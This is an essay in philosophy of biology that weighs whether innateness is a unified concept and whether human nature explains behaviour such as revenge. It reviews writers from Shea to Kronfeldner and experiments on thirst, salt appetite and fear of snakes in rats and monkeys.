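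How much this loosens the links between the properties depends on how much information selection has stored in culture, and there are reasons to doubt that it has stored much. People often copy whatever seems to work, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that the more transmission depends on such intelligent choices, the less it resembles natural selection. It is also unclear why anyone would share a useful discovery, since keeping it secret would give them an advantage over their neighbours. Shea replies that people can't easily hide what they do every day, that parents benefit from teaching their own children, and that groups whose members shared information may have outcompeted other groups. He acknowledges that many biologists doubt that such competition between groups is important in other species. He also leaves open how much of culture comes from selection and how much from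 discoveries that individuals made for themselves.

Shea nevertheless concludes that the rough clustering found in other animals is absent from recent human behavioural adaptations. His argument doesn't quite establish that, because human genes also store the results of selection. Where a human trait relies on those genes, the properties should go together for the same reasons as in hummingbirds. He has shown that people have a second way of acquiring adaptations, but not how many of their adaptations they acquire that way.

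### Two hundred invented traits

According to Cofnas's summary, critics charge that the properties are associated only weakly or not at all. A weak association may not be enough to justify using one word, even though it means the properties go together more often than they would by chance. Some invented figures show why.

Imagine two species, each with 200 traits, 100 of which are adaptations. One species has little culture, and selection on genes closely links being an adaptation with being unlearned. In the other, culture has weakened this link by producing many adaptations that its members learn.

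| | Little culture | Much culture |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptations that are unlearned | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Other traits that are unlearned | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| All traits that are unlearned (the base rate) | 100 of 200, or 50% | 60 of 200, or 30% |
| Chance that an adaptation is unlearned | 80% | 40% |
| Gain over the base rate | 30 points | 10 points |

Suppose a biologist calls every adaptation "innate", and a listener has to say which traits are unlearned. A listener who doesn't know which traits the biologist calls innate does best by always giving the more common answer. In the species with little culture, "learned" and "unlearned" are each right for 100 traits, while in the other species "learned" is right for 140.

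A listener who trusts the word will answer "unlearned" for each trait the biologist calls innate and "learned" for the rest. In the species with little culture, the listener gets 80 of the adaptations and 80 of the other traits right, or 160 in all, which is 60 more than by ignoring the biologist. In the species with much culture, the listener gets 40 and 80 right, or 120 in all, which is 20 fewer than by ignoring the biologist.

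Yet in the second species, adaptation and being unlearned still go together more often than they would by chance. If they were unrelated, only 30 of its 100 adaptations would be unlearned, instead of 40. This doesn't justify using one word for both, because most of the adaptations are still learned. A listener who knew these figures and was told that a trait is an adaptation would raise the estimated chance that it is unlearned from 30 to 40 per cent, but would still guess that it is learned.

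With the other figures unchanged, using the word breaks even when exactly half the adaptations are unlearned. If 60 were unlearned, someone using the word would get 140 answers right, compared with 120 without it. So even someone who accepts everything Shea says about culture can't tell whether "innate" helps or misleads without knowing roughly what proportion of human adaptations are learned. No one has estimated that proportion by counting traits.

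### Khalidi's network of causes

Khalidi thinks innateness is a natural kind, meaning a grouping that reflects how the world works and supports reliable inferences and explanations. He limits the claim to cognitive capacities and allows that biologists may have no further use for the word.

The philosopher Richard Boyd's well-known theory holds that a natural kind is typically a set of properties that some underlying mechanism keeps together. Samuels applied this theory to innateness in 2007. Khalidi doubts that all innate capacities share one mechanism, and he gives two largely innate diseases as an illustration. Huntington's disease results from an abnormally long repeated sequence near the tip of chromosome 4, whereas various mutations can cause cystic fibrosis. He expects the genetic background of innate capacities to be at least as varied. He thinks the properties associated with innateness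 go together because they influence one another.

His list has nine properties. An innate capacity tends to

- need only a trigger, an input that contains less information than the capacity itself
- develop without learning
- appear early
- be invariant across environments
- be canalized
- occur in all cultures, though not necessarily in every person
- work independently of other mental systems
- resist change by those systems
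- develop best during a critical period.

A capacity that needs only a trigger doesn't have to wait for learning, so it can appear early. It can also emerge in many environments, and therefore in all cultures. Canalization is one of the main ways organisms achieve invariance, and a critical period can help by setting development on a fixed path. Khalidi acknowledges that some of these links are weak and all have exceptions.

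He supports the links with examples from psychology. Researchers raised chicks in circular, rectangular or C-shaped cages and found no difference in how well the birds used the geometry of a space to reorient themselves. They took this invariance as evidence that the ability needs little or no experience of right-angled corners. After being turned around several times, children aged 18 to 24 months rely only on the shape of a room to reorient themselves, while adults use other clues as well. The developmental psychologists Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke took the children's behaviour as a sign of a separate mental system for geometry.

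Khalidi gives the most detailed answer yet to Mameli's demand for a causal story, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The chick experiment measured invariance, and the researchers inferred from this that the ability needed only a trigger, so the experiment isn't independent evidence that the two properties go together. Many of Khalidi's examples come from a single research programme whose members already believe in innate "core" knowledge, so they are better evidence that these psychologists rely on the links than that the links hold. Some of his other links are nearly true by definition. If an input contains too little information to teach a capacity, it follows that the capacity doesn't come from learning.

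Khalidi also sensibly leaves out adaptation, because many innate disorders are harmful, and universality, because eye colour and blood type vary from person to person. But adaptation is central to Shea's cluster, so the two philosophers are defending different clusters. Even if Khalidi's nine properties do go together, nobody could use his result to argue that a trait is unlearned because it is an adaptation.

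Khalidi replies to Shea with the example of reading and writing. If they were a cultural invention that occurred in every culture and was highly canalized, an observer might wrongly conclude that they were innate. Khalidi thinks this doesn't count against innateness as a kind, any more than nephrite's resemblance to jadeite counts against jadeite. He concedes that it may be harder to tell which capacities are innate. This matters a good deal, because people want to predict the remaining properties from the ones they have observed, and a kind is not much help with that if they can't distinguish it from its imitations.

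Khalidi and Mameli also disagree about what scientists should do with a muddled word. Mameli compares innateness to the older concept of mass, which he says physicists replaced with rest mass and relativistic mass. Khalidi compares it to heat instead. Until the middle of the 18th century, scientists did not clearly separate the energy in a cup of hot water from its temperature. When two equally hot cups are poured together, the energy adds up but the temperature stays the same. Scientists learned the distinction, and everyone kept the word "heat". Teachers could likewise explain that innate traits are unlearned but not always present at birth. The comparison is fair, although scientists kept "heat" alongside two separate terms, which they use whenever the difference matters.

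### An umbrella term

It is also possible to defend the word without claiming that it names a natural kind. Northcott and Piccinini do this in *Conceived This Way* (2018). They call a trait innate to the degree that its causes lie in the organism at its origin, which for animals that reproduce sexually is conception. These causes include the genes and other contents of the fertilised egg. Everything else belongs to the environment. To measure what the internal causes contribute, one compares the actual trait with the trait that other internal causes would have produced in the same environment:

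contribution = T(I, E) − T(I*, E)

T is the value of the trait, I is the actual internal causes, I* is the internal causes chosen for comparison, and E is the environment. If a woman is 2 metres tall and would have been 1.8 metres with her friend's internal causes, her own internal causes contributed 0.2 metres. The answer would change if she compared herself with a different friend.

Northcott and Piccinini don't include adaptation or universality in their definition, but they explain why both often accompany innateness. Selection usually produces adaptations by favouring some internal causes over others. Members of a species also share many of these causes, which is the simplest way for a trait to become typical. This is Shea's explanation without the theory of representation, and it has the same gap. Selection may usually work this way for bills and limbs, but whether it does for human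 behaviour is in dispute. Northcott and Piccinini accept that if culture and flexibility shape people more than many writers have supposed, many human traits are less innate.

Northcott and Piccinini mainly argue that a term can be useful even if it covers very different mechanisms. "Money" covers coins, bank transfers and, in some places, conch shells. Doctors call injuries and diseases "fatal" although these kill in many different ways, and some would not kill a patient who got treatment. They also remark that jewellers still find the word "jade" useful.

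These comparisons work because people who hear the words know what to expect. Someone who reads that a wound is fatal expects the patient to die and infers little else. "Innate" doesn't yet set such clear expectations. In Nettle's alien experiment, people who read that a behaviour was innate also inferred that it was typical of the creature's kind, which does not follow on Northcott and Piccinini's definition. Immunologists, whom Northcott and Piccinini cite as a success, avoid the problem by giving the word a fixed technical meaning. To them, the innate part of the immune system responds to infections immediately and in a general way, while the acquired part changes in response to particular infections. Psychologists have not agreed on a fixed technical meaning.

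## Can human nature still explain what people do?

Someone who never used the word "innate" could still say that people seek revenge because it is human nature. People say this to excuse a brawl or to predict that a ceasefire won't last. This one explanation could answer any of three questions.

The desire for revenge raises three questions. The first is why it spread through the species. Perhaps selection favoured people who retaliated, because others became wary of harming them. The second is how any one person comes to have the desire. Children might learn it from relatives, or they might feel it the first time somebody wrongs them, even if they have never seen anyone take revenge. The third is why the desire resists change, if it does, when governments, priests or therapists try to reduce it.

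Whether a trait is an adaptation bears on why it is widespread. Whether it is learned or psychologically primitive bears on how people acquire it. Canalization bears only partly on how strongly the trait resists change, because it concerns what protects a trait while it develops, and a trait that develops in nearly everyone could still be easy to give up. Universality doesn't answer any of these three questions, and it is the fact to be explained in the first.

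Imagine three islands where everyone takes revenge on thieves.

| | Why did revenge spread? | How does a child come to want it? | What happens when courts arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island A | Selection favoured genes for it, because avengers lost fewer animals | Without seeing any example | Most people soon give it up |
| Island B | Families that taught it lost fewer animals and raised more children | By learning from older relatives | Hardly anyone gives it up, because neighbours shun those who do |
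| Island C | It is a by-product of selection for anger and a good memory | Without seeing any example | Hardly anyone gives it up |

A visitor who knew that revenge is an adaptation could rule out only Island C, and would still not know whether children learn it. Knowing instead that children need no example would let the visitor rule out Island B, but not predict what courts would do. On Island B, revenge persists because of something outside the avenger, the neighbours' contempt for anyone who lets a theft pass.

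A nature shared by everybody also can't explain why people act differently. If a merchant cheats two brothers and only one of them burns down the merchant's barn, what the brothers have in common doesn't explain the difference. Nor does a shared nature explain why two countries have different rates of revenge killing. People often appeal to "human nature" in just these cases, when someone has done something that most people in the same position would not have done.

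### Hull and the missing essence

If humans had an essence, it might explain both what makes someone human and what causes the traits that humans typically have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* gives gold as a model. Having the atomic number 79 makes something gold and also accounts for its yellow colour.

The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in 1986 that species have no such essences. A species may have a trait that all its members share and no other organism has, but he thought such cases "temporary, contingent and relatively rare". Evolution depends on variation among the members of a species. Even if all living people shared a trait that no other organism had, their descendants could lose it and still be human, because their ancestry makes them human.

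Hull also rejected the looser proposal that an animal is human if it has enough of the traits on some list. Taxonomists had tried sorting organisms by overall similarity, and he thought their efforts showed that the same organisms can be divided into species in indefinitely many ways.

These arguments work well against the idea that some inner property determines who is human. They don't depend on what "innate" means, because ancestry would still determine who belongs to the species even if all the innateness-related properties always occurred together. They also barely affect the explanation of revenge, because something can cause a trait in most people without determining who is human.

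Genetic variation would still threaten explanations by human nature if people who differ in their genes also differed in the mechanisms those genes build. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue against this possibility because a complex adaptation needs many genes, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If the necessary genes varied much from person to person, hardly anyone would inherit the full set.

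An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a mechanism needs the right variant of each of 50 genes, and each right variant occurs in a proportion *p* of people, independently of the others. Then the proportion of people with the whole mechanism is *p*⁵⁰. If *p* is 0.9, that is about half of one per cent. If *p* is 0.99, it is about 60 per cent, and if *p* is 0.999, about 95 per cent. In reality, a mechanism can often develop normally despite an unusual variant. But the calculation shows why a complex adaptation built by genes should be nearly universal, even though no two people except identical twins are genetically alike.

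This is a good reason to infer universality from adaptation, at least for complex traits that depend on many genes. It doesn't apply to malaria resistance from the sickle-cell variant, which depends on a single gene, or to adaptations that people learn. It also doesn't establish whether the desire for revenge is a complex adaptation.

### Machery's field guide

Edouard Machery accepts Hull's case against essences but still thinks there is a human nature. *A Plea for Human Nature* (Machery 2008) defines it as the set of properties that humans tend to have because of the evolution of their species. His examples include walking on two legs, being able to speak, and feeling fear at an unexpected noise. A person who lacks that fear because of damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, is no less human. Other animals may share the trait, and the set may change over time.

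Machery doesn't need a unified notion of innateness, because he requires only that a trait of human nature be typical of humans and that evolution explain why. The trait can be an adaptation, a by-product, the result of a constraint on development, or a neutral trait that spread by chance. It can also depend on experience. Children have to hear language before they can speak, for example, and Machery allows that social learning may help to explain how a trait develops.

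Machery has to say which typical traits evolution explains. Evolution seems to have contributed to all of them, including the belief that water is wet, since nobody could form that belief without an evolved sense of touch. Machery replies that this belief has no evolutionary history, because it is not a modification of some older trait. Human shame probably is such a modification. He thinks it developed from an emotion that the last common ancestors of humans and the great apes already had.

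This test counts more traits as part of human nature than Machery wants. The Latin alphabet is a modification of older alphabets, and most adults in the world can now read some script, but few people would say that reading belongs to human nature in his sense. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner (2018), in *What's Left of Human Nature*, objects more generally that Machery's account is too broad because culture can evolve too.

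Machery could reply that he means only biological evolution, and he does hold that if a trait belongs to human nature, social learning alone can't explain its occurrence. But then he would have to exclude revenge on Island B, where it is typical and selection favoured it, because children learn it from their relatives. He would be using how people acquire a trait to decide how it spread.

The more common criticism is that Machery's human nature is just a list, which doesn't explain anything. Machery himself compares it to a field guide to birds. Aristotle thought a shared nature explains why we can generalise about human beings, but when Machery says they have a nature, he means only that we can generalise about them. Few people would object to human nature in this sense. Griffiths, in *Reconstructing Human Nature*, takes its existence for granted, because otherwise the humanities and social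 sciences could study only individuals and particular groups.

Machery has a partial answer. On his account, saying that revenge belongs to human nature means that it has some evolutionary explanation and that people don't pick it up purely from their culture. This is like a doctor saying that an illness is viral without knowing which virus causes it. The claim rules out some explanations without identifying the correct one, and it concerns only how revenge spread.

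The list also depends on how one describes the traits. Kronfeldner points out that almost any trait becomes typical if the description is abstract enough. Hardly anyone speaks Finnish, but nearly everyone speaks a language. Few people have burned down a barn in revenge, but nearly everyone has resented an injury and perhaps imagined getting even. A more abstract description of revenge is safer to call typical, but less useful for predicting what anybody will do.

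### Mechanisms

Samuels (2012) proposed that human nature is the set of mechanisms that produce the traits people share, rather than the traits themselves. If it were the traits themselves, using it to explain what people typically do would be circular. In *Being Human is a Kaleidoscopic Affair*, Kronfeldner (2024) makes the underlying point that a cause is different from its effect, so human nature as a cause can't be the same as human nature as a description.

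Suppose people have a mechanism that tracks who has harmed them, estimates how likely that person is to do it again, and adjusts their anger to match. This could explain why deliberate injuries make people angrier than accidental ones, and why an apology helps. It could also explain differences between societies, because the same mechanism would estimate a lower risk and produce less anger where courts reliably stop offenders. If the mechanism exists, a psychologist who understood it could make predictions that no list of human traits would support.

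This explanation does not require the mechanism to be innate in every sense, or perhaps in any. Literate adults, for example, have a mechanism for recognising written words. It works so automatically that they are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. The mechanism explains this delay even though every reader acquired it through years of practice and writing is far too recent for selection on genes to have built a reading system. It is also hard to switch off, so a learned mechanism can resist change.

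Elsewhere, Samuels defends a notion of innateness as psychological primitiveness, but his account of human nature doesn't depend on it. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in separating human nature from innateness. *Human Nature, Natural Pedagogy, and Evolutionary Causal Essentialism* (Heyes 2018) discusses the theory that genetic evolution has made human infants receptive to teaching. Heyes treats this theory as typical of the widely held view that human nature is rooted in genetic evolution, and she challenges that view. On her alternative, cultural evolution can shape the mechanisms too. She would repair the concept of human nature rather than abandon it.

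The weakness of Samuels's proposal is that it postpones the three questions. We can learn from a mechanism what happens in a person who wants revenge, but we can still ask why the mechanism spread, how a child comes to have it and whether anything could change it. The answers may be as independent of one another as they were on the three islands.

### The ant and the nest

Griffiths and Karola Stotz have changed their minds about whether human nature explains anything. In *How the mind grows* (2000), they held that "human nature" describes how people generally turn out but doesn't explain why. In a later chapter, *A Developmental Systems Account of Human Nature*, they insisted that a good concept of human nature must explain what humans have in common.

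On their new view, human nature is the process of human development, and the whole developmental system explains how people turn out. The system includes genes, the chemical and other factors that regulate them, and a "developmental niche" of things that each generation reliably passes on to the next, such as parental care, tools and language. Something that affects a child belongs to the system only if there is an evolutionary explanation of why development interacts with it.

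Stotz and Griffiths' best argument for including the environment is that human infants are so helpless. They write that, judging by brain size at birth in other primates, human babies ought to be born at 18 months of age. Much of the brain's development therefore takes place among other people. They compare this with an ant, which also develops in surroundings that its kind has built. Taking the egg out of the nest to discover the ant's real nature would produce an animal that is "either dead or biologically meaningless".

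If they are right, we shouldn't look for the natural form of revenge by asking what someone who grew up alone would do. If human children have always had siblings to quarrel with and elders who comment on their quarrels, and human development evolved to make use of both, then the elders' comments are as much a part of human nature as the genes are.

Stotz and Griffiths reject a unified notion of innateness outright. They think that fixity, typicality and purpose are independent, and they want to explain fixity by canalization and reliable resources, typicality by the normal working of the developmental system, and purpose by selection. They also count differences between people as part of human nature, whereas Machery leaves out traits that differ between men and women. He admits that field guides usually have pictures of both sexes, and that he finds the broader view attractive. He keeps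 the narrower one because he thinks social scientists and common sense already give differences plenty of attention.

Kronfeldner and two colleagues objected in 2014 that a human nature containing the whole developmental system is too big to help describe or explain anything. Stotz and Griffiths reply by quoting the biologist Patrick Bateson's remark that "development is complicated". They add that nobody has to study the whole system at once, just as a biochemist can find out how two proteins interact without studying every protein in the cell.

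This is a good answer to the worry that their view makes research unmanageable, but a weaker defence of the phrase "because it is human nature". An explanation has to single out something that made a difference. "His elders praised him for hitting back" does that, and so would a finding about a hormone. "The human developmental system produced it" is true of nearly everything people reliably do, including both hitting back and forgiving. On this view, human nature works better as the name of a subject scientists study than as a cause of particular behaviour.

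Grant Ramsey, another philosopher of biology, offers a way to make such claims more specific. He defines human nature as the pattern of traits that go together across all the lives existing humans could lead. As Stotz and Griffiths explain, he rates each association between an earlier trait and a later one by its pervasiveness (*p*), the proportion of lives that contain the earlier trait, and its robustness (*r*), how dependably the later trait follows.

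Take 1,000 possible lives, with invented figures, and treat *r* as a simple proportion.

| Earlier event | Lives containing it | *p* | Of these, lives with retaliation | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone wrongs the person | 980 | 0.98 | 392 | 0.40 |
| Someone publicly insults the person as a young man, in a place without courts | 50 | 0.05 | 45 | 0.90 |

The broad description covers almost everyone but predicts revenge poorly, while the narrow one predicts it well but covers few people. "People seek revenge" sounds as if a single description both covered almost everyone and predicted revenge well. Stotz and Griffiths aren't sure whether Ramsey's robustness is a correlation or a measure of cause. The difference matters a great deal here, because a correlation of 0.9 between lacking courts and seeking revenge might arise because places without courts also have more weapons.

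Ramsey considers several ways to define "innate" on these scales. An innate association might be one with a high *r*, or one with high values of both, or one that involves no learning. He admits that the last definition might leave few innate traits or none, because so much of development involves learning. His account of human nature works with any of these definitions.

### One channel of inheritance

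Kronfeldner thinks part of the disagreement comes from using one concept to classify, describe and explain. In her account, ancestry determines membership of the species, typical traits make up the description, and the developmental resources that produce those traits provide the explanation.

Her own candidate for explanatory human nature is narrower than that of Stotz and Griffiths. It consists of the biologically inherited resources that are typical of humans, and she locates it in the population rather than in each person. A population can have a stable pool of resources even though no single member carries all of them. She thinks other philosophers, who have tried to revive essences as internal causes of human traits, wrongly assume that the cause must lie inside each individual.

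Kronfeldner rejects innateness as an explanation of why human nature seems fixed, because innateness concerns only the development of individuals and its meaning is as disputed as that of "human nature". She replaces it with stability over time. On her account, a trait is part of the description of human nature if it is typical and recurs across generations because of what people inherit biologically.

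In her 2024 paper she uses "innate" to mean "biologically inherited", which keeps one of the things people have meant by the word. But she doesn't have to assume that the other properties come with it. Zebra finches inherit the means of learning a song, and singing recurs reliably in every generation because of that inheritance, yet each young male learns his song from an adult.

Kronfeldner agrees that biological and cultural resources interact too closely to separate in any one person, for revenge as much as for height. But they can be separated across a population, because culture can change while biological inheritance stays nearly the same. Suppose revenge killings in a region fall from 30 a year to 3 within two generations of the first courts opening. The gene pool can hardly have changed enough to explain the fall. Biological inheritance might still help explain why people felt wronged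 both before and after, and why humans hold grudges and many other animals don't.

So whether biological inheritance explains revenge depends on what we are comparing. Kronfeldner accepts this: she holds that no set of resources matters most for every question, and in 2024 she allows that one could also choose the broader notion that includes all developmental resources. Her narrower notion is reasonable for comparing species or very long periods, but poor for comparing neighbouring countries, which people more often want to do when they argue about crime or war.

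She adds that explanations of human behaviour can affect that behaviour. People who hear that revenge is natural may feel less need to restrain themselves, and revenge then becomes more common and seems even more natural. She calls this a looping effect. If it happens with revenge, then revenge would be hard to change partly because people believe it can't change. The size of the effect is unknown, and measuring it would require studies of particular behaviours.

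### Does the concept earn its place?

The Cambridge philosopher Tim Lewens doubts that the concept of human nature is of much use. He argued in 2012 that biologists could respect only an extremely permissive notion of it, which covers whatever humans are reliably disposed to do. He was writing about human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes and other technology to improve healthy people. Some opponents object that enhancement would alter human nature. This objection has little force on the permissive notion, because people have already altered human nature many times, for instance by taking up farming and writing.

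Lewens doesn't rely on any notion of innateness, but his doubt is strong because there is no unified one. If being part of human nature guaranteed that a trait was ancient, unlearned and hard to change, learning that a trait belonged to human nature would tell us a lot. Without those guarantees, learning that revenge is part of human nature tells us little more than that people often seek it.

Ramsey (2012), in *How Human Nature Can Inform Human Enhancement*, accepts Lewens's criticisms of Machery but not Lewens's conclusion. On Ramsey's account, knowing about human nature means knowing which traits tend to follow from which others. That would be useful to anyone planning to change people. For example, if a drug that reduced anger also made people less willing to report crimes, a government would want to know that before approving it.

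Ramsey is right that such knowledge is valuable, but all of its value lies in the particular finding about anger and reporting. Calling the finding a fact about human nature adds nothing that the government could use. The usefulness of such findings therefore doesn't show that anyone needs the general concept of human nature.

In *Divide and Conquer*, Kronfeldner (2018) reaches a similar verdict for different reasons. She thinks her three concepts all pick out something real, but she would drop the expression "human nature" because it is ambiguous, scientists don't need it, and people have often used it to treat others as less than human. She also explains why scholars keep fighting over it. Since Greek antiquity, writers have used "nature" to claim authority for their own methods. One medical text attributed to Hippocrates insisted that the "sacred disease", probably something like epilepsy,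 had a natural cause like any other illness. This also implied that the sick should consult physicians instead of people who offered purifications and incantations. A psychologist who calls revenge human nature may likewise be suggesting that we should ask psychologists about it rather than historians.

### If "innate" goes, does human nature go too?

Critics of explanations by human nature can use an argument against innateness. They may say that explaining revenge by human nature means tracing it to something innate. But "innate" covers several properties, and a trait can have some without the others. On this argument, the explanation fails because there is no single thing to trace revenge to.

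This argument does succeed against the everyday explanation. According to Stotz and Griffiths, the ordinary idea of human nature is just the folk idea of animal natures applied to people, and it assumes that fixity, typicality and purpose go together. They cite research by the psychologist Ilan Dar-Nimrod and colleagues showing that when people attribute a trait to genes, they tend to see the trait as less changeable and more natural, discount its other causes, and see the members of a group as more alike. Someone who hears that revenge is human nature could easily draw the same conclusions, and would then treat that one statement as an answer to all three questions.

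The argument fails against Samuels, Kronfeldner, and Stotz and Griffiths, because none of them explains a trait by calling its cause innate. A mechanism or resource explains revenge if it helps to produce revenge. The reading mechanism explains how people read even though it is learned. Stotz and Griffiths compare the everyday idea of human nature with how hot an object feels. In winter, a metal bench feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature because metal conducts heat away from the skin faster. Physicists gave up "feels hot" as a scientific measure and explained the feeling by temperature, quantity of heat and conductivity.

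This reply helps a defender of human nature less than it may seem to, because it gives up what made the everyday explanation attractive. People who say that revenge is human nature usually mean that it was bound to happen or that it will go on happening. A mechanism supports neither conclusion until someone has found out how it responds to different conditions, which means measuring something like a reaction norm for revenge. If the anger it produces depends on an estimate of future harm, a working court could greatly reduce revenge without changing the mechanism.

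A diplomat who predicts that a ceasefire will fail because revenge is human nature therefore needs evidence about revenge's resistance to change. It would help to know how often revenge continued after earlier ceasefires, and what the people who gave it up stood to lose by doing so. Evidence that our ancestors benefited from revenge, or that toddlers hit back before anyone has taught them to, doesn't show how hard revenge is to change.

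## In which senses are basic human drives innate?

An innate drive is a basic motivation that supposedly exists before learning. Thirst, fear and sexual desire look like the safest human examples, since few people would guess that anyone has to learn to look for water when thirsty. A drive could be canalized, species-typical, unlearned or an adaptation, and most studies have tested only one of these properties. Nearly all the experiments that controlled an individual's upbringing used rats or monkeys, because nobody can ethically raise children who have never been thirsty or seen anyone frightened.

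### Thirst

Grove and Knight (2024), in *The neurobiology of thirst and salt appetite*, call both appetites innate, and the biology supports this. When a mammal loses water, its blood becomes more concentrated and draws water out of its cells. Neurons in two small structures near the middle of the brain respond to this, probably because they shrink, and they activate other cells that make the animal drink. In the 1950s Bengt Andersson infused concentrated salt solution into this part of the brain in goats, and one goat drank nine litres in an hour. Animals with damage there hardly drink. People get thirsty when the concentration of their blood rises by only 1 to 3 per cent.

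A young animal can detect dehydration without looking for water. Two-day-old rats swallow more of the water that an experimenter puts in their mouths when they are dehydrated. But in *The Acquisition of an Appetite*, Hall, Arnold and Myers (2000) found that dehydrated rats of weaning age do not look for water until they have experienced water while dehydrated. One such experience can be enough. Preventing early dehydration delays the searching.

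Myers and Hall (2001), in *Effects of prior experience with dehydration and water on the time course*, then asked which part of the experience matters. They found that starting to drink while dehydrated made a difference, but dehydration alone or exposure to water alone did not. In a later test, rats that had drunk while dehydrated didn't drink more in total, but they did more of their drinking near the beginning. Young rats normally get this experience soon after weaning, when dry food makes them thirsty. In 2002, Mark Changizi, Hall and another colleague argued that rats also have to learn what to seek when they are short of food.

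*Thirst-induced anorexias and the ontogeny of thirst in the rat* puts the end of thirst's development earlier. It describes experiments in which dehydrated rats refused solid food before weaning, as dehydrated adults do, and concludes that thirst is fully developed by then. The two sides measure different things. A pup that refuses dry food and gulps water is responding sensibly to dehydration, but it still may not walk across a cage to a water spout.

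Even very early responses might need something from the environment. *Development evolving* (Blumberg, 2016) describes an experiment on another reflex that rats have at birth, turning over when they fall on their backs. April Ronca, Jeffrey Alberts and colleagues sent pregnant rats into orbit and brought them back two days before they gave birth. When the researchers released the pups upside down in warm water, many didn't try to turn over, though they had recovered after a week of normal gravity. No one has found a similar requirement for swallowing when dehydrated, but one could exist even though pups do this at two days old.

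Learning also helps to end thirst. Drinking brings relief long before the water reaches the blood. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) let animals drink without absorbing the water. The animals' thirst neurons still became less active, in proportion to how much the animals drank, and stayed that way for tens of minutes. The effect faded with repeated sham drinking, so the relief seems to be a learned prediction that water is coming. Zachary Knight is an author of both this paper and the review that calls thirst innate. The two papers are compatible if "innate" applies to the detector and the urge, but not to everything that turns the urge on and off.

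Perhaps mammals evolved to rely so much on learning because they get water in so many ways. Wild rabbits may drink little or nothing for up to nine months of the year, because they eat juicy plants. An animal born with a fixed rule to seek pools would do badly where it had to get its water from leaves.

It is less clear how well development protects thirst from unusual early experience. In *Exclusively drinking sucrose or saline early in life alters adult drinking behavior*, Volcko, Brakey and colleagues (2020) weaned rats onto plain water, sugar water or weak saline and gave them nothing else to drink for at least seven weeks. After a salt injection, the rats raised on sugar water or saline drank less water than those raised on plain water. After a night without fluids, though, the sugar-water group drank as much water as the plain-water group.

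The detector very probably works much the same way in people, who have the same brain structures and respond to similar changes in the blood. It is less clear whether people need to learn what young rats learn. Babies get food and water together in milk, and adults then give them drinks for years, so children have every opportunity to learn it, but that doesn't show that they need to.

### Salt

Salt appetite gave almost the opposite result. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013), 12 rats learned that whenever one lever slid out of the wall, a device would squirt a solution about three times as salty as seawater into their mouths. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

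Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that make the body act as though it is dangerously short of salt, a condition new to them. The next day the salt lever came out without any salt, and the first time it appeared, the rats rushed over to sniff and nibble it. They had never tasted salt in that condition, so they couldn't have learned that it would taste good. Their interest in the other two levers didn't change. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

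The paper describes this with a formula. Leaving out rewards further in the future, it comes to

V = r + log κ

where V is how strongly a cue attracts the animal, r is the value it has learned to give the cue, and κ (kappa) stands for its present bodily state. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose r is −2 for the salt lever, and that salt shortage raises κ to 100. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so V becomes 2.6, and the lever attracts the rat although r is the same as before. (These numbers are invented.) If κ rose for every cue, the other levers would have become more attractive too. So something in the rat has to connect a shortage of salt with the taste of salt in particular, and the rats had no opportunity to learn that connection.

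They did have to learn what the lever signalled, and the training with the sugar lever may have taught them that levers are worth approaching. The result also depends on what the rat has to do. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar water while hungry didn't favour that lever when thirsty, unless they had drunk sugar water while thirsty before. The blog post *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* compares the two results and suggests that distance from the reward explains much of the difference. In one of Balleine's experiments, rats that had trained hungry kept pressing a lever for food after they were full but didn't open the flap in front of the food, so fullness had changed only the last step. Distance from the reward seems a better explanation than salt appetite being innate and thirst not, since Robinson and Berridge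 themselves mention studies in which salt-starved rats failed to work for salt.

Salt appetite can appear very early. According to *Intracerebroventricular injection of renin in the neonatal rat reveals a precocious sodium appetite* (1994), rat pups first take in extra salt in response to a real salt deficit at 12 days old. But when researchers injected renin, which sets off one of the body's salt-shortage signals, into the brains of three-day-olds, the pups preferred salt solution to water and avidly licked dry salt. Experience can also change the appetite. In *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014) call it an "innate instinct" and report that a single day of drinking saline markedly altered adult rats' preference for salt.

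The best-known human case is a small boy whom Lawson Wilkins and Curt Richter described in 1940. His damaged adrenal glands left his body unable to retain salt, and he survived because he craved it and ate it by the handful. He died in hospital on an ordinary diet. But many patients with failing adrenal glands report no such craving, and most people who love salty food have all the salt they need. The unlearned link between salt shortage and the taste of salt may therefore be weaker in people than in rats.

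### Fear of snakes

*Prefrontal influences on the function of the neural circuitry underlying anxious temperament* describes rhesus monkeys as "naturally fearful of snakes". The monkeys in the study hesitated longest before reaching for food when a real snake was nearby, and less when the snake was a toy. This hesitation measures their fear but does not show where it came from.

Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and their colleagues looked for the origin of monkeys' fear of snakes. In 1984 they had young monkeys with no fear of snakes watch their parents react fearfully to real and toy ones. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* recounts that five of the six observers became afraid, and that their fear carried over to new settings. One session can be enough for a monkey to learn the fear. Mineka and Cook (1993), in *Mechanisms Involved in the Observational Conditioning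 of Fear*, also found that observers who saw the frightened monkey but not the snake were upset at first but soon stopped reacting, while those who could see the snake stayed afraid.

Monkeys can learn this fear from each other, but they don't learn to fear everything as readily. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, edited videotapes so that the same frightened monkey seemed to be reacting to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, flowers or a toy rabbit. After 12 sessions, the monkeys that watched feared the snake or the crocodile but not the flowers or the rabbit.

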